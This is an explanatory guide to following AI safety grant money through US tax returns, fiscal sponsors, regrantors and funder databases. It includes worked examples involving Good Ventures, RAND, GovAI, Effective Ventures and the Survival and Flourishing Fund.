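Some fiscal sponsors pass the money to a separate organization, so their own returns include a second grant. Others take the project in and employ its staff, so the money appears as salaries and other costs. Effective Ventures Foundation USA takes in several projects this way. Its list of highly paid staff for the year to June 2024, on ProPublica's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa*, includes Owain Evans as a researcher at Truthful AI, with pay of $172,222. No grant list would show that money going to Truthful AI, but his job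 title shows that the project was based at Effective Ventures.

Projects also leave their sponsors. Lightcone received its money through the Center for Applied Rationality in 2022–23, but in 2024 another funder paid Lightcone Infrastructure directly. A reader who searched only for "Lightcone Infrastructure" might conclude that Lightcone had no earlier funding.

### When the purpose is "general support"

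Good Ventures also gave the Center for Applied Rationality $350,000 for "general support". The center could have spent this on its own programs, on Lightcone or on both. Counting it all as Lightcone's would raise Lightcone's total from $500,000 to $850,000, and the only evidence for doing so is that the center also received Lightcone's money.

The same problem is much larger at Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in the UK and the US that hosted projects linked to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Good Ventures gave the British charity two grants for general support, of $5.5 million and $5.925 million. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*, which reproduces the funder's entry, gives the same $11,425,000 total and describes the charity as "a federation of organizations". The return also lists grants to the charity for the careers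 adviser 80,000 Hours, the pledge group Giving What We Can and a book launch. The general support could have paid for any of these, or for shared costs such as accounting.

The funder's page is less helpful here than it was for the Fund for Alignment Research, because it places the two grants under building a community of people focused on global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. It is safest to exclude the $11.4 million from the AI safety total and list it separately as money whose use is unknown.

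### Regrantors

Effective Ventures also ran grantmaking funds. The Long-Term Future Fund makes many of its grants for AI safety, while the Effective Altruism (EA) Infrastructure Fund mainly supports the movement's own groups and services. Good Ventures' return has four lines with the purpose "EA Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund":

| Recipient | Amounts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) | $1,500,000 and $650,000 | $2,150,000 |
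| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $1,650,000 and $2,070,000 | $3,720,000 |
| Both | | $5,870,000 |

The return does not divide the money between the two funds, so the Long-Term Future Fund's share could be anything from almost nothing to almost all of it. Splitting it in half would be a guess. A fifth line, for $4,929,000, names only the EA Infrastructure Fund, so a reader can exclude it from the Long-Term Future Fund's total.

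#### The second step

US tax filings do not cover the $2.15 million after it reached the British charity, EV UK, which publishes its accounts in Britain. Since the year to June 2023, those accounts have not included the US charity, because EV UK gave up control of it in December 2022 (EV UK, 2023).

The other $3.72 million went to the US charity, which files Form 990. Some of its returns are under its old name, the Centre for Effective Altruism USA. Effective Ventures' *Form 990* (2023), for the year to June 2022, has that name but the same EIN, 47-1988398.

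Good Ventures listed the same charity as both the Centre for Effective Altruism and Effective Ventures in a single return. Of the $18.5 million it paid the charity that year, only $4.9 million is listed under the new name, Effective Ventures. The return gives no EINs for recipients, so the best clue that the two are the same charity is their shared San Francisco address. Open Philanthropy (2023) explains the change on its page about an office in Harvard Square, where it says that an earlier grant to the Centre for Effective Altruism and the new one to Effective Ventures "went to the same organization".

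The Centre for Effective Altruism continued as a project within Effective Ventures and later prepared to become independent. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2024) describes a $990,000 grant to the US charity for the costs of that move. The name "Centre for Effective Altruism" can therefore refer to the whole charity in an older return, but to one of its projects or a new organization in a later one.

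Data sites can confuse the British and American charities too. Cause IQ's page for the US charity includes a $5,925,000 grant from Good Ventures, but Good Ventures' return lists a grant of that amount to the charity in Oxford.

The US charity's returns name only some of the final recipients. Grantable's *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc* reports 60 grants totaling $9.5 million in the year to June 2024, out of $42.6 million the charity spent. Another $5.5 million went to pay for officers and staff. The remaining $27.6 million would include grants to individuals, grants abroad and the running costs of its projects.

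The Long-Term Future Fund often supports independent researchers and students, but the return gives only the number of individual recipients, not their names.

Even a grant with a named recipient can't be traced to Good Ventures, because the funds pool money from many donors. If Good Ventures supplied 40% of a fund's income, a reader could reasonably attribute 40% of every grant to it as an accounting rule, but this would not show whose money paid for a particular project.

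### Three more regrantors

A regrantor's return reveals more when the regrantor fills in the purpose column carefully. Founders Pledge Inc., which helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, files the least informative returns of the three. In Kindora's list of 50 Founders Pledge grants, every purpose is "fund charitable activities".

That description is adequate when the recipient does one thing. Founders Pledge gave $1,096,000 to the Center for AI Safety, $726,000 to Palisade Research and $584,000 to MATS Research, all of which work on AI safety. But it gave more than these three received together to five intermediaries:

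| Intermediary | Amount |
|---|---|
| Players Philanthropy Fund | $804,000 |
| Ashgro | $741,500 |
| Longview Philanthropy USA | $562,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | $520,000 |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | $510,000 |
| Total | $3,137,500 |

Readers can't tell from the return how much of the $3.1 million was for AI. Kindora labels the grants 2025, but that may be the year of filing, so the grants could have been made in 2024.

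Longview Philanthropy USA, which advises large donors on catastrophic risks, describes its grants more fully. Its 2024 return, as reproduced by the data site Siviq, lists three grants with the same purpose, to strengthen "best practices for AI governance in Europe". They went to Rethink Priorities ($219,000), the Players Philanthropy Fund ($51,000) and the AI Objectives Institute ($18,843). A reader can confidently count all $288,843 as AI governance, but can be less sure who did the work, because two of the three recipients often receive money for other groups.

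Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety and other projects, has the most informative filing of these organizations. Its US charity is legally named Manifold for Charity, according to Manifund's *Grant Agreement*. The charity's 2024 return, also on Siviq, usually names the project in the purpose column. For example, it lists $57,367 to Ashgro for AI Safety Camp and $19,160 to Rethink Priorities for Apollo Research, which tests AI models. It also lists $106,000 to Effective Ventures for the Long-Term Future Fund, another regrantor.

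Good descriptions do not help with recipients whose names the form leaves out. The table divides each charity's grants for 2024.

| Grants | Longview Philanthropy USA | Manifund's US charity |
|---|---|---|
| To US organizations, named | $455,128 | $1,577,660 |
| To US individuals, not named | $0 | $1,126,055 |
| Abroad, not named | $892,714 | $416,488 |
| Total | $1,347,842 | $3,120,203 |
| Share with a named recipient | 34% | 51% |

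The named grants add up exactly to the first row for both charities, so no US organization is missing from the lists. Siviq's copy divides Manifund's foreign grants among three regions, but the regional amounts total only $279,958, leaving $136,530 with no region.

Longview's return also lists only some of the grants it influences. Much of its work is recommending grants that donors then make themselves, and those grants appear in the donors' returns, if anywhere.

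### Counting one dollar three times

Suppose a foundation gives a regrantor $100,000. The regrantor gives the money to a small research group's fiscal sponsor, and the sponsor passes it on to the group, with neither taking a fee.

| Return | Recipient listed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's Form 990-PF | Regrantor | $100,000 |
| Regrantor's Form 990 | Fiscal sponsor | $100,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor's Form 990 | Research group | $100,000 |
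| Total of all three | | $300,000 |

All three returns are correct, but adding them together turns each dollar into three. The group received $100,000.

Dividing by three does not always work. If the sponsor employs the group's staff, it reports no grant to the group, and the total is $200,000. If the regrantor and the sponsor each keep 5%, the reported grants are $100,000, $95,000 and $90,250, which total $285,250. The fees also make the overlap harder to spot because the amounts no longer match.

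The solution is to count the money at only one point in the chain. Counting at the start measures what funders gave, including fees, while counting at the end measures what research groups received but misses much of the money that went to individuals and groups abroad.

For example, someone counting grants to final recipients and using Effective Ventures' return should leave out Manifund's $106,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, since the grants it paid for belong in that return. If they aren't using that return, they should include the $106,000 and note that the final recipients are unknown.

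Leaving out a regrantor's return can make the total for grants too low. Some of the regrantor's money comes from individuals, who don't file charity returns, so its grant list may be the only place where that money appears.

### How each step adds delay

Each organization in a chain of grants has its own fiscal year and filing deadline. The table traces a grant that leaves a foundation in June 2023, assuming every organization takes the full extension.

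| Step | Date of payment | Fiscal year | Return due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation pays regrantor | June 2023 | July 2022 to June 2023 | May 15, 2024 |
| Regrantor pays fiscal sponsor | December 2023 | July 2023 to June 2024 | May 15, 2025 |
| Fiscal sponsor pays research group | March 2024 | January to December 2024 | November 17, 2025 |

The research group received its money within nine months, but the last return was not due until 29 months after the first payment. The regrantor added a full year because it received the money just before its fiscal year ended and paid it out in the next one, and the sponsor added six months.

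An intermediary adds no delay if it receives and passes on the money in the same fiscal year and files at about the same time as its funder. Good Ventures and Effective Ventures USA both have fiscal years that end in June. Cause IQ added a batch of grants that included the Good Ventures grant on August 10, 2024, and added Effective Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 ten days later. A grant that Effective Ventures received and passed on within that year would have become visible at both steps at almost the same time.

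Regrantors can also hold money for much longer. Longview Philanthropy USA took in $10.0 million in 2024 and still had $6.7 million at the end of the year. Any grants it made from this money in 2025 belong in a return that was due by November 16, 2026, with the extension. Any grants made from it in 2026 will take another year to appear.

### Following a grant forwards

To find out who ended up with a grant:

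1. Copy the recipient's name, address, purpose and amount from the funder's return, along with the dates the return covers.
2. Check whether the recipient is an intermediary. A mixture of unrelated purposes, as with the Players Philanthropy Fund, is a strong sign.
3. Search the funder's website for the exact amount, since its page may name the project.
4. Find the intermediary's EIN and open its return for the same period and the one after. Look for the project's name in the purpose column, then for the same amount or slightly less.
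5. If the next recipient is also an intermediary, repeat the steps.

A shared project name or unusual amount is good evidence that two grant entries involve the same money. Similar dates alone are weak evidence, because most intermediaries receive and make many grants each year.

Manifund's free tool Trace can speed up the search by combining more than 20 sources, including tax returns and funders' own lists. Its cause-area labels come mostly from AI and may be wrong. The same grant can appear in both a tax return and a funder's list, so totals are worth checking for duplicates.

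The chain usually breaks in one of these places:

| Where the money goes | What the next return shows | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| A project the sponsor runs itself | Salaries and other costs | Job titles in the pay list |
| An individual | The number of people and a total | The regrantor's own grant list |
| A group abroad | Region, purpose and amount | The group's accounts in its own country |
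| A fund with many donors | Grants with no link to a particular donor | The fund's reports, for each donor's share of its income |
| An intermediary's general budget | All its spending together | The funder's page on the grant |

### Following a grant backwards

The first step in tracing a research group's funding is to check whether the group was a charity at the time. If it was not, its donation page or an old grant agreement may name the sponsor. The next step is to search funders' returns for the sponsor and read the stated purpose of every grant to it, since the group's name may appear only there. If one of the funders is a regrantor, the next step is to look for that regrantor's funders.

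Tracing a grant back to its original donor often ends at a donor-advised fund. Grantable's page *Effective Ventures Foundation Usa Inc* lists $75.0 million in grants to the charity from 19 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sponsors donor-advised funds, paid $45.4 million, about 60% of the total.

Effective Ventures USA reported $185.8 million in contributions over the three fiscal years to June 2024. Grantable's list covers only about 40% of that amount, even allowing for the fact that the years don't match exactly. The rest presumably came from individuals, companies and foreign organizations, which are even harder to find because they don't file US returns that list their grants.

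Schedule A, where a public charity shows that it has broad support, can provide another clue about where its gifts came from. Gifts from other public charities generally count in full toward that support, while gifts from any other donor count only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years. The charity reports the combined amount above that limit.

For Longview Philanthropy USA, which had only one year of figures, the 2% limit was $200,154 and the excess was $99,846. These add up to exactly $300,000, so a single donor that was not a public charity very probably gave that amount. The rest of Longview's $10.0 million came from public charities or from donors who each gave no more than the limit. Donors of the second kind would have had to number about 50 to supply it all, so most of the money probably came through other public charities, such as the sponsors of donor-advised funds.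 A search for the $300,000 donor could start with private foundations' returns, which would list a grant of that size to Longview by name.

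## Checking a funder's grant database against its tax return

A funder's grant database and its tax return cover much of the same giving, but the database usually explains better what a grant was for, while the return shows who legally paid whom. Comparing them can show which project a vague line in the return refers to, or that a grant came from another payer. Coefficient Giving's database and Good Ventures' return for July 2022 to June 2023 are a good example because Good Ventures pays for many of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends.

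### What Coefficient Giving publishes

Each of Coefficient Giving's funds has its own database, which lists "the vast majority" of the grants it has ever made, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. New entries usually appear within a few months of the grant, though Coefficient Giving sometimes waits for the grantee to announce it first. Some entries combine several similar grants. In rare cases, Coefficient Giving leaves a grant out because publishing it could threaten the grantee's safety or privacy, or make the work much less effective.

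An earlier Open Philanthropy policy gives the examples of grantees in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charitable projects, and grantees working on contentious political issues, where opponents could use the information to prepare. It also mentions a backlog that sometimes delayed publication. In 2023, Open Philanthropy stopped naming most of the individuals it funded and removed some names from older pages, but Good Ventures' return for that period still names them.

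From 2012 to mid-2025, most grants also had their own page with a short summary of the work. These summaries sometimes include the detail that confirms a match with the tax return, such as the name of the charity that received the money on a project's behalf. Most newer grants have only a database entry, so later returns will be harder to check. Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2026 will be the first to cover a period almost entirely after the change.

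### How to match the two records

In 2025, Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants had five columns: title, organization, focus area, amount and date. It had no column for the payer or the recipient's EIN, and a few fields were blank, including the amount of one grant to the University of Texas. The return has the recipient's legal name and address, but no date for most grants. The amount is therefore the best way to match grants between the list and the return.

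1. **Use the same dates.** Start with database entries from July 2022 to June 2023. Keep the entries from the year before and the year after in a second list, because the database gives the date of the award rather than the payment.
2. **Match the amounts.** An exact match on an unusual figure is strong evidence. A round figure is much weaker: the return has at least six payments of exactly $1,500,000, for purposes that include chicken welfare and a long COVID trial.
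3. **Compare the recipients.** If the names differ, check whether the organization in the return hosts the project in the database, or used to have another name.
4. **Compare the purposes.** This helps most when one recipient has several grants of similar size.
5. **Sort what is left by the likely reason.** The table gives the main ones.

| Likely reason for a mismatch | Where to look next |
|---|---|
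| Award and payment fell in different years | The returns for the years before and after |
| The funder paid in installments | The list of grants approved for future payment |
| Someone else paid | Returns of other payers, such as sponsoring organizations |
| The recipient has another name | Returns and websites of possible hosts |
| One entry covers several grants | All lines with the same program name |
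| The payment was for a contract | The return's list of contractors |
| The amount changed or the grantee returned money | An older copy of the database, or the grantee |

It helps to cross off each line once it has a match, so that it cannot match a second entry.

### A workshop under another name

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches how to manage the risks of AI. Open Philanthropy describes a $50,532 grant to GovAI for a workshop on compute governance, the idea of managing AI by overseeing the computing power it needs. Good Ventures' return for 2022–23 does not list GovAI as a recipient.

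Searching the return for the amount finds the grant. Good Ventures Foundation reported paying $50,532 to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford for a "workshop on compute governance". A copy of the database entry in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop* (2026) gives the date as September 2022, which falls near the start of the year the return covers.

The names probably differ because the workshop grant was paid through an intermediary. Open Philanthropy's page on an earlier GovAI grant, for $2,537,600, says the money went "via the Centre for Effective Altruism", but the workshop's page doesn't mention this arrangement.

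A second grant supports that reading. Open Philanthropy lists $19,200 to GovAI for a research assistant, and the return lists $19,200 to the Centre for Effective Altruism for "research assistant". A reader with only the return would have no reason to count that grant as AI governance.

The length of a grant in the database doesn't show how many payments there were. The earlier grant was for two years, but the return lists no payment of $1,268,800, half the total, to either organization. Good Ventures may have paid the whole amount before July 2022, or another payer may have made the grant.

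### Four payments to RAND

RAND, a large policy research organization, received four payments from Good Ventures in the year to June 2023, totaling $26,666,667. The return lists their purpose only as "general support", and the grant database explains two of the four.

| Amount in the return | Published grant | What RAND used it for |
|---|---|---|
| $10,500,000 | Same amount | Technology policy training, a research fund, a graduate school and a center for China studies |
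| $10,000,000 | None found | Unknown |
| $5,500,000 | Same amount | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| $666,667 | None found | Unknown |

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could choose how to spend both published grants. Open Philanthropy lists the $5.5 million grant under potential risks from advanced AI, though the research fund covers "emerging technology and security priorities" more broadly. The head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grantmaking recommended the $10.5 million grant, but some of it went to the graduate school and the China center. A reader could reasonably count all of it as AI safety funding because of who recommended it, or leave out the parts with no clear link to AI, but the page does not divide the money among the four uses.

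#### A payment before its award date

The dates of the larger grant seem to be in the wrong order. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* gives October 2023 as the award date, but the return shows that Good Ventures had already paid $10.5 million by June 30. The award date may be when RAND decided how to use the money, or there may have been two gifts of the same size.

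Later payments make a second $10.5 million gift unlikely. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists nine payments from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, totaling $39,333,334. Subtracting the four in this return leaves five payments worth $12,666,667. If one of those was another $10.5 million, the other four would total about $2.2 million. But Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* describes a $2.5 million gift in April 2024. If Good Ventures paid that gift by the end of June, the five payments could not include a second $10.5 million.

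A reader who used only database entries dated July 2022 to June 2023 would have missed the $10.5 million grant, so the second list, with entries from the years on either side, is worth keeping.

#### Promises to RAND

The return also lists five future payments to RAND, totaling $23,833,333. One is for $1,333,333, which together with the $666,667 already paid makes exactly $2 million. The $666,667 was therefore probably the first third of a three-year grant, and the matching database entry would be for $2 million. Similarly, the unexplained $10 million payment could be half of a $20 million grant, because the return lists another $10 million as a future payment.

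Two of the other promises are for $2.5 million each. They may be the April 2024 gift and a May 2025 gift that Good Ventures describes in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. The 2024 gift funded the same two initiatives as the $5.5 million grant, and the 2025 gift funded the same four as the $10.5 million grant, which suggests they continued those grants. If these gifts are the ones promised, Good Ventures had promised the money by June 2023, and the database dates the second gift almost two years after the promise. The match is uncertain because $2.5 million is a round number.

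### One entry for a class of fellows

Some database entries have no single counterpart in the return. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* lists $1,840,000, awarded in April 2022, for a class of fellows. The return has 25 awards to people in the "AI Fellows Program", totaling $1,712,368.

The totals are close, but they probably measure different things. The entry covers one class and may include several years of support, while the return covers one year and probably includes people from several classes. The $127,632 difference should therefore not be treated as money not yet paid.

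To match the entry properly, a reader would need a list of the 2022 fellows from another source. They could then add up the fellows' awards in each return from 2022 onward and compare the total with $1,840,000. If the payments stopped at about that amount, that would be good evidence of a match.

Smaller combined entries can be impossible to match. Open Philanthropy's *AI Funding for Individuals Work and Study Support* gives a total of $113,372 for people it does not name. Many combinations of the return's 202 awards to individuals would come close to that total, so finding one would be almost no evidence that those were the same grants.

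Combined entries also affect grant counts. The database has one entry for the fellowship class, while the return has a line for each person's award, so comparing the number of entries with the number of lines would make the database look much less complete than it is.

### A published grant that Good Ventures did not report

The most useful mismatch involves the Center for AI Safety. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* describes a $1,433,000 grant awarded in February 2023. The grant paid for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop, and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

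The February 2023 grant is not in the return, although that month falls in the middle of the return's year. Good Ventures reported two payments to the Center, of $5,160,000 and $4,025,729, both for general support. The Center is also not listed among the grants approved for future payment, so a late payment is an unlikely explanation.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF), which holds one of Coefficient Giving's donor-advised funds, reported $1,455,200 for the Center in 2023. Subtracting the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $22,000 grant leaves $1,433,200, only $200 more than the missing grant.

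SVCF therefore very probably paid the grant on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The last $200 could be a small gift from another donor. The $22,000 may have reached the Center by another route, but then the similar amounts would be a remarkable coincidence. If the match is right, Open Philanthropy recommended about 98% of a payment that SVCF's return describes only as "Sciences".

A page on Good Ventures' website therefore doesn't prove that Good Ventures paid for a grant. Adding both this grant and SVCF's payment to the Center to the total from Good Ventures' return would count the $1.4 million twice.

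### Other reasons the records differ

When a grant is paid in installments, the database can show the full amount while the return's main list shows only one year's payment. Open Philanthropy's database lists $2,320,000 for Should We Studio, which makes educational videos about effective altruism, but the return's main list shows half of that. According to a statement attached to the return, Good Ventures paid $1,160,000 on January 12, 2022, and the same amount on January 3, 2023. The statement covers few AI grants, so a reader will usually have to rely on the list of future payments. For example, Northeastern University received $281,064 for research on how language models work and had another $281,064 approved, so the figure to look for in the database is $562,128.

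**Awards just outside the return's year.** Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* lists a $364,893 grant to AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, and dates it June 2022. The return covers a year starting July 1 and has no payment of that amount. Good Ventures may have paid the grant that same June, so the previous year's return is the first place to check.

One recipient can appear under several names. Open Philanthropy funded the Centre for Effective Altruism's move to independence with two simultaneous grants, $990,000 to Effective Ventures' US charity and $460,000 to the British charity, so someone looking for a single payment of $1,450,000 would not find it. Some foreign universities receive money through a separate US charity. The University of Queensland is in Australia, but Good Ventures' return lists "The University of Queensland in America", with an address in Washington,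 DC. The database can also name a researcher, as it does for a $680,000 grant to Daniel Kang for research on AI benchmarks, while a return might list a grant like that under a university.

**Contracts and investments.** The database covers "grants, contracts, and investments", according to its own description, which DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* reproduces. For example, Open Philanthropy published a $105,767 contract with the university William & Mary to support the research lab AidData. On a foundation's tax return, a payment like that belongs with the contractors, and an investment belongs in a different part. Open Philanthropy published only contracts with "grant-like" purposes, such as research on a priority topic, which may be why a reader could find a contractor in the return but not in the database. One payment to check is the $690,000 that Good Ventures paid Rethink Priorities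 for consulting.

The amount in a grant database can change after it is first published. Open Philanthropy's page on a general support grant to GovAI lists $1,500,000, with a note that the amount "was updated in March 2024". A later list from Open Philanthropy shows $3,000,000 for GovAI's general support in 2023. These appear to be the same grant, which Open Philanthropy may have increased. Comparing an old copy of the database with a new return could reveal a difference that no longer exists, so it helps to record the date of each copy. DataHub's downloadable version, which has the same five columns as the 2025 list, can help show an entry's earlier contents.

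The database lists $481,000 for Alianima, an animal welfare group in Brazil, while the return's attached statement lists $431,119 for what seems to be the same project. Exchange rates could explain the difference, or Open Philanthropy could have reduced the grant. A reader who accepted only exact matches would miss this likely match.

Good Ventures got back $2,202,899 from earlier grants during the year, about 0.7% of what it paid out. The tax return does not list the grantees or show whether they had canceled projects or had money left over. If the database still shows the original amounts, it overstates what those grantees kept.

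### AI grants that seem to be missing from the database

Six of the eight AI-related payments checked in Good Ventures' return correspond to published grants. They are $10.5 million and $5.5 million to RAND, two small grants to GovAI, $463,693 to the Players Philanthropy Fund for research on language models, and $4,025,729 to the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy lists the Center for AI Safety grant at the same amount. The six total $20.6 million of the $31.2 million checked.

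The two exceptions are the other RAND payments, which total $10,666,667. They may not be AI safety grants, since RAND works on many subjects and the return gives no details. Or they may be in the database as parts of larger grants.

The return lists more than 50 payments to organizations for AI work, and the eight checked here are not a random sample, so they can't give a reliable match rate for the whole return. A full check would record every payment as matched, probably matched or not found. It would also need a complete copy of the database, because a search of individual grant pages can easily miss a grant.

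#### Why a missing entry does not prove concealment

Delays, combined entries, installments and name changes explain more mismatches between the database and the tax return than deliberate omission does, so a reader should rule them out first. Concealment is still possible, because Coefficient Giving occasionally leaves grants out on purpose.

Paying through Good Ventures is also a poor way to hide a grant, because anyone can eventually find the recipient in its tax return. A donor-advised fund would give Coefficient Giving much more privacy.

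Open Philanthropy would gain little by hiding two large gifts to RAND, because it published several others, including how RAND used them.

The policy also leaves room for a fair number of omissions, since "vast majority" is not a precise figure. In its privacy policy, Coefficient Giving says only that "many grants" are published. If the database left out 5% of the 464 awards in this return, 23 would be missing. A few unlisted grants would therefore be consistent with what Coefficient Giving tells the public.

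If a payment still has no match, the best step is to ask the funder or the recipient, giving the exact amount and the return's dates so they can easily identify it. If the grantee could be at risk, as an activist under a hostile government might be, it is better to ask privately before drawing attention to the payment.

The check also cannot find a grant that Coefficient Giving left out of its database if it recommended the grant to a payer whose return does not identify the grant. Such grants could exist even if the database matched Good Ventures' return perfectly.

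### Comparing the totals

The totals in the two records can differ by hundreds of millions of dollars even if both are accurate. ProPublica lists $377.4 million in charitable disbursements for Good Ventures in the year to June 2024. If Coefficient Giving had directed a hypothetical $650 million in calendar year 2024, the gap would be $272.6 million.

Part of the gap could come from the dates, since the two periods overlap only from January to June 2024. Good Ventures' payments from July to December 2024 are in its next return. If it paid much more in those six months than in the last six months of 2023, the gap for calendar year 2024 would be smaller.

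Part of the gap between the database and the tax return could come from the difference between promises and payments, if Coefficient Giving counts multiyear grants in full when it approves them. A funder whose giving is growing will often approve more than it pays.

The rest would be money from other payers. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund spent $58.6 million in 2024, although some of that may not have gone to grants. Subtracting all of it would leave $214.0 million to be explained by timing differences, the donor-advised funds, Coefficient Giving Advisors and outside donors who paid directly. The public records do not show how much each accounts for.

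The gap may be larger than this, because charitable disbursements include the cost of making grants and Coefficient Giving's total may not. That cost was $16.7 million of the $337.7 million disbursed in the year to June 2023. If the share was similar the next year, about $19 million of the $377.4 million did not go to grantees.

Adding up the grants in the database would not give a complete total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide to funders, bases its Coefficient Giving figures on public grants in two of Coefficient Giving's funds, and its author does not know the total for non-public grants. Such an estimate is best treated as a minimum for what those funds approved, though it can exceed what they paid in the same year.

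The most recent grants can't be checked yet. For payments after June 2025, probably only the database is available.

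## Money that appears in no US charity's grant list

Comparing a grant database with a tax return works only if the payer files a return. Individuals, companies, governments and most foreign charities pay for AI safety work without giving the IRS a public list of their grants. US advocacy bodies list their grants but don't have to name their donors.

If the recipient is a US charity that files the full Form 990, it reports the money as income on its own return. Part VIII divides that income by type.

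| Source of the money | Where it appears in the recipient's return | How far that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Individual or donor's LLC | Other contributions | Only a total, though Schedule B may give the size of a large gift |
| 501(c)(4) body | Other contributions | The payer's own return names the recipient |
| Foreign charity | Other contributions | Only a total, but the payer's accounts at home may name the recipient |
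| Government grant | Government grants | A total for all governments, without the agencies' names |
| Company or government contract | Program service revenue | The type of service, but not the customer |
| Investment in a company | Nowhere | Companies file no public tax return |

The recipient's size also affects how easily a grant can be noticed in its income. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $1,305,000 from Jaan Tallinn for the AI Futures Project and $433,000 for a lab at Cornell University. The AI Futures Project grant could be a noticeable part of a small charity's income, while the Cornell grant would be hard to pick out among a large university's gifts.

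### Individuals who give directly

Tallinn's giving is unusually easy to follow because the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the source of funds for each grant it recommends. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Tallinn as the source of every grant in the 2025 round, which totaled $34.33 million. About $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

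The main round for 2026 was much larger, at $63.64 million, and Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder. Where both men supported a group, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists two amounts, apparently in the same order as their names. If so, the amounts total about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz.

The source column also helps show which payments should appear in a US filing.

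| Source | Grant | Amount | Where the payment should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | The Future Society, 2023 | $365,000 | Form 990 of FLI or of a sponsoring organization |
| Jaan Tallinn | The Future Society, 2023 | $11,000 | No filing, if he paid directly |
| The Casey and Family Foundation | Lightcone, 2021 | $500,000 | Form 990-PF, if it is a US private foundation |
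| Jaan Tallinn | Lightcone, 2021 | $380,000 | No filing, if he paid directly |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Palisade Research, 2026 | $1,360,000 | Form 990-PF if Good Ventures paid, but no filing if he did |
| Jaan Tallinn | Palisade Research, 2026 | $482,000 | No filing, if he paid directly |

A reader who relied only on tax returns would see The Future Society's larger grant from the 2023 round but could miss the smaller one. The same reader might see Moskovitz's share of the Palisade grant and conclude that he was the only funder.

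#### Looking for FLI's share

In the second half of 2023, the fund listed four grants with FLI as a source, and FLI's share of them totaled $1,548,000. Kindora's list of FLI's grants doesn't show any of the four under the recipient's name for the amount of FLI's share, even though FLI is a US public charity and its grants to US groups should be easy to find.

FLI may have paid for the 2023 grants from an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (SVCF). Kindora lists a $10 million grant from FLI to SVCF for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission" and labels it 2024. That year must be wrong, because FLI gave only $7.3 million to charities in 2024 and $9.2 million in 2023, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. The SVCF grant and the two others that Kindora labels 2024 add up to $13.37 million, the same as the total for US grants in FLI's 2021 return. FLI therefore very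 probably gave SVCF the $10 million in 2021, and could have used that money for the 2023 grants. If it did, they should be listed in SVCF's return.

Kindora lists a $365,000 grant from FLI to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. That is exactly the amount of FLI's share for The Future Society, but the fund rounds most of its amounts to the nearest thousand, so a matching amount is weak evidence unless the recipient matches too.

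#### Recommended, pledged and paid

The fund lists the grants it recommended, and some of that money may never be paid. According to the 2025 announcement, Tallinn might not complete grants that prove too difficult or slow to make. About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million was matching pledges, which he pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere.

Some pledges have demanding conditions. Tallinn pledged the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) up to $696,000, at 25 cents for each dollar it raised from others. To collect the full amount, GovAI had to raise $2,784,000 by September 30, 2026. Its tax return could show whether its total income was high enough to make that possible, but not how much Tallinn paid.

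The list can also change after publication. The announcement listed $101,000 for the University of Toronto for a research group on AI safety. A later version splits the money equally between Toronto and the University of Michigan, so half would be income for an American university rather than a foreign one.

#### Tallinn's own total

Tallinn also publishes a yearly total. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported that his donations had funded $51 million in "endpoint grants" in 2024, not all of it for AI. The term seems to mean money for the groups that do the work, since he counted $2.0 million in overhead and software separately.

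The fund's lists for its 2024 rounds include only about $39 million from him. The other $12 million could include gifts he made outside the fund, or grants that he and the fund assign to different years. He seems to count a grant in the year he decided on it, even if the payment was late, so his totals may not match the income on recipients' returns for the same year.

A five-year pledge he made in 2020 gave him a reason to publish these figures. For 2024, it required him to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, which came to $42 million. The pledge ended that year. He plans to keep giving, but US charity law doesn't require him to keep reporting it.

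#### Grants with no US return on either side

In 2024, the fund's Initiative Committee, which recommends grants outside the regular rounds, listed 28 grants from Tallinn totaling $16.6 million. They include $4 million to Mila (an AI research institute in Montreal), $1.2 million to HitRecord AI Safety Project LLC, and a $200,000 gift to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. None of these three recipients would normally file a Form 990.

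The payer probably didn't submit a US charity filing either, because the fund processes the committee's grants through Survival and Flourishing Corp, which appears to be an ordinary company. The Mila grant is in the published list, but it probably doesn't appear in any US charity filing by the payer or the recipient.

Most individual donors publish nothing comparable, so recipients' websites and acknowledgements in research papers are the best sources for their gifts.

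### Companies that donors own

State business registers usually show that a donor's LLC exists and who accepts legal papers for it, but many do not list the owner. If the LLC or a group it funds hires federal lobbyists, the lobbyists' reports list their client and the issues they lobbied on, but not the grants that paid for the work.

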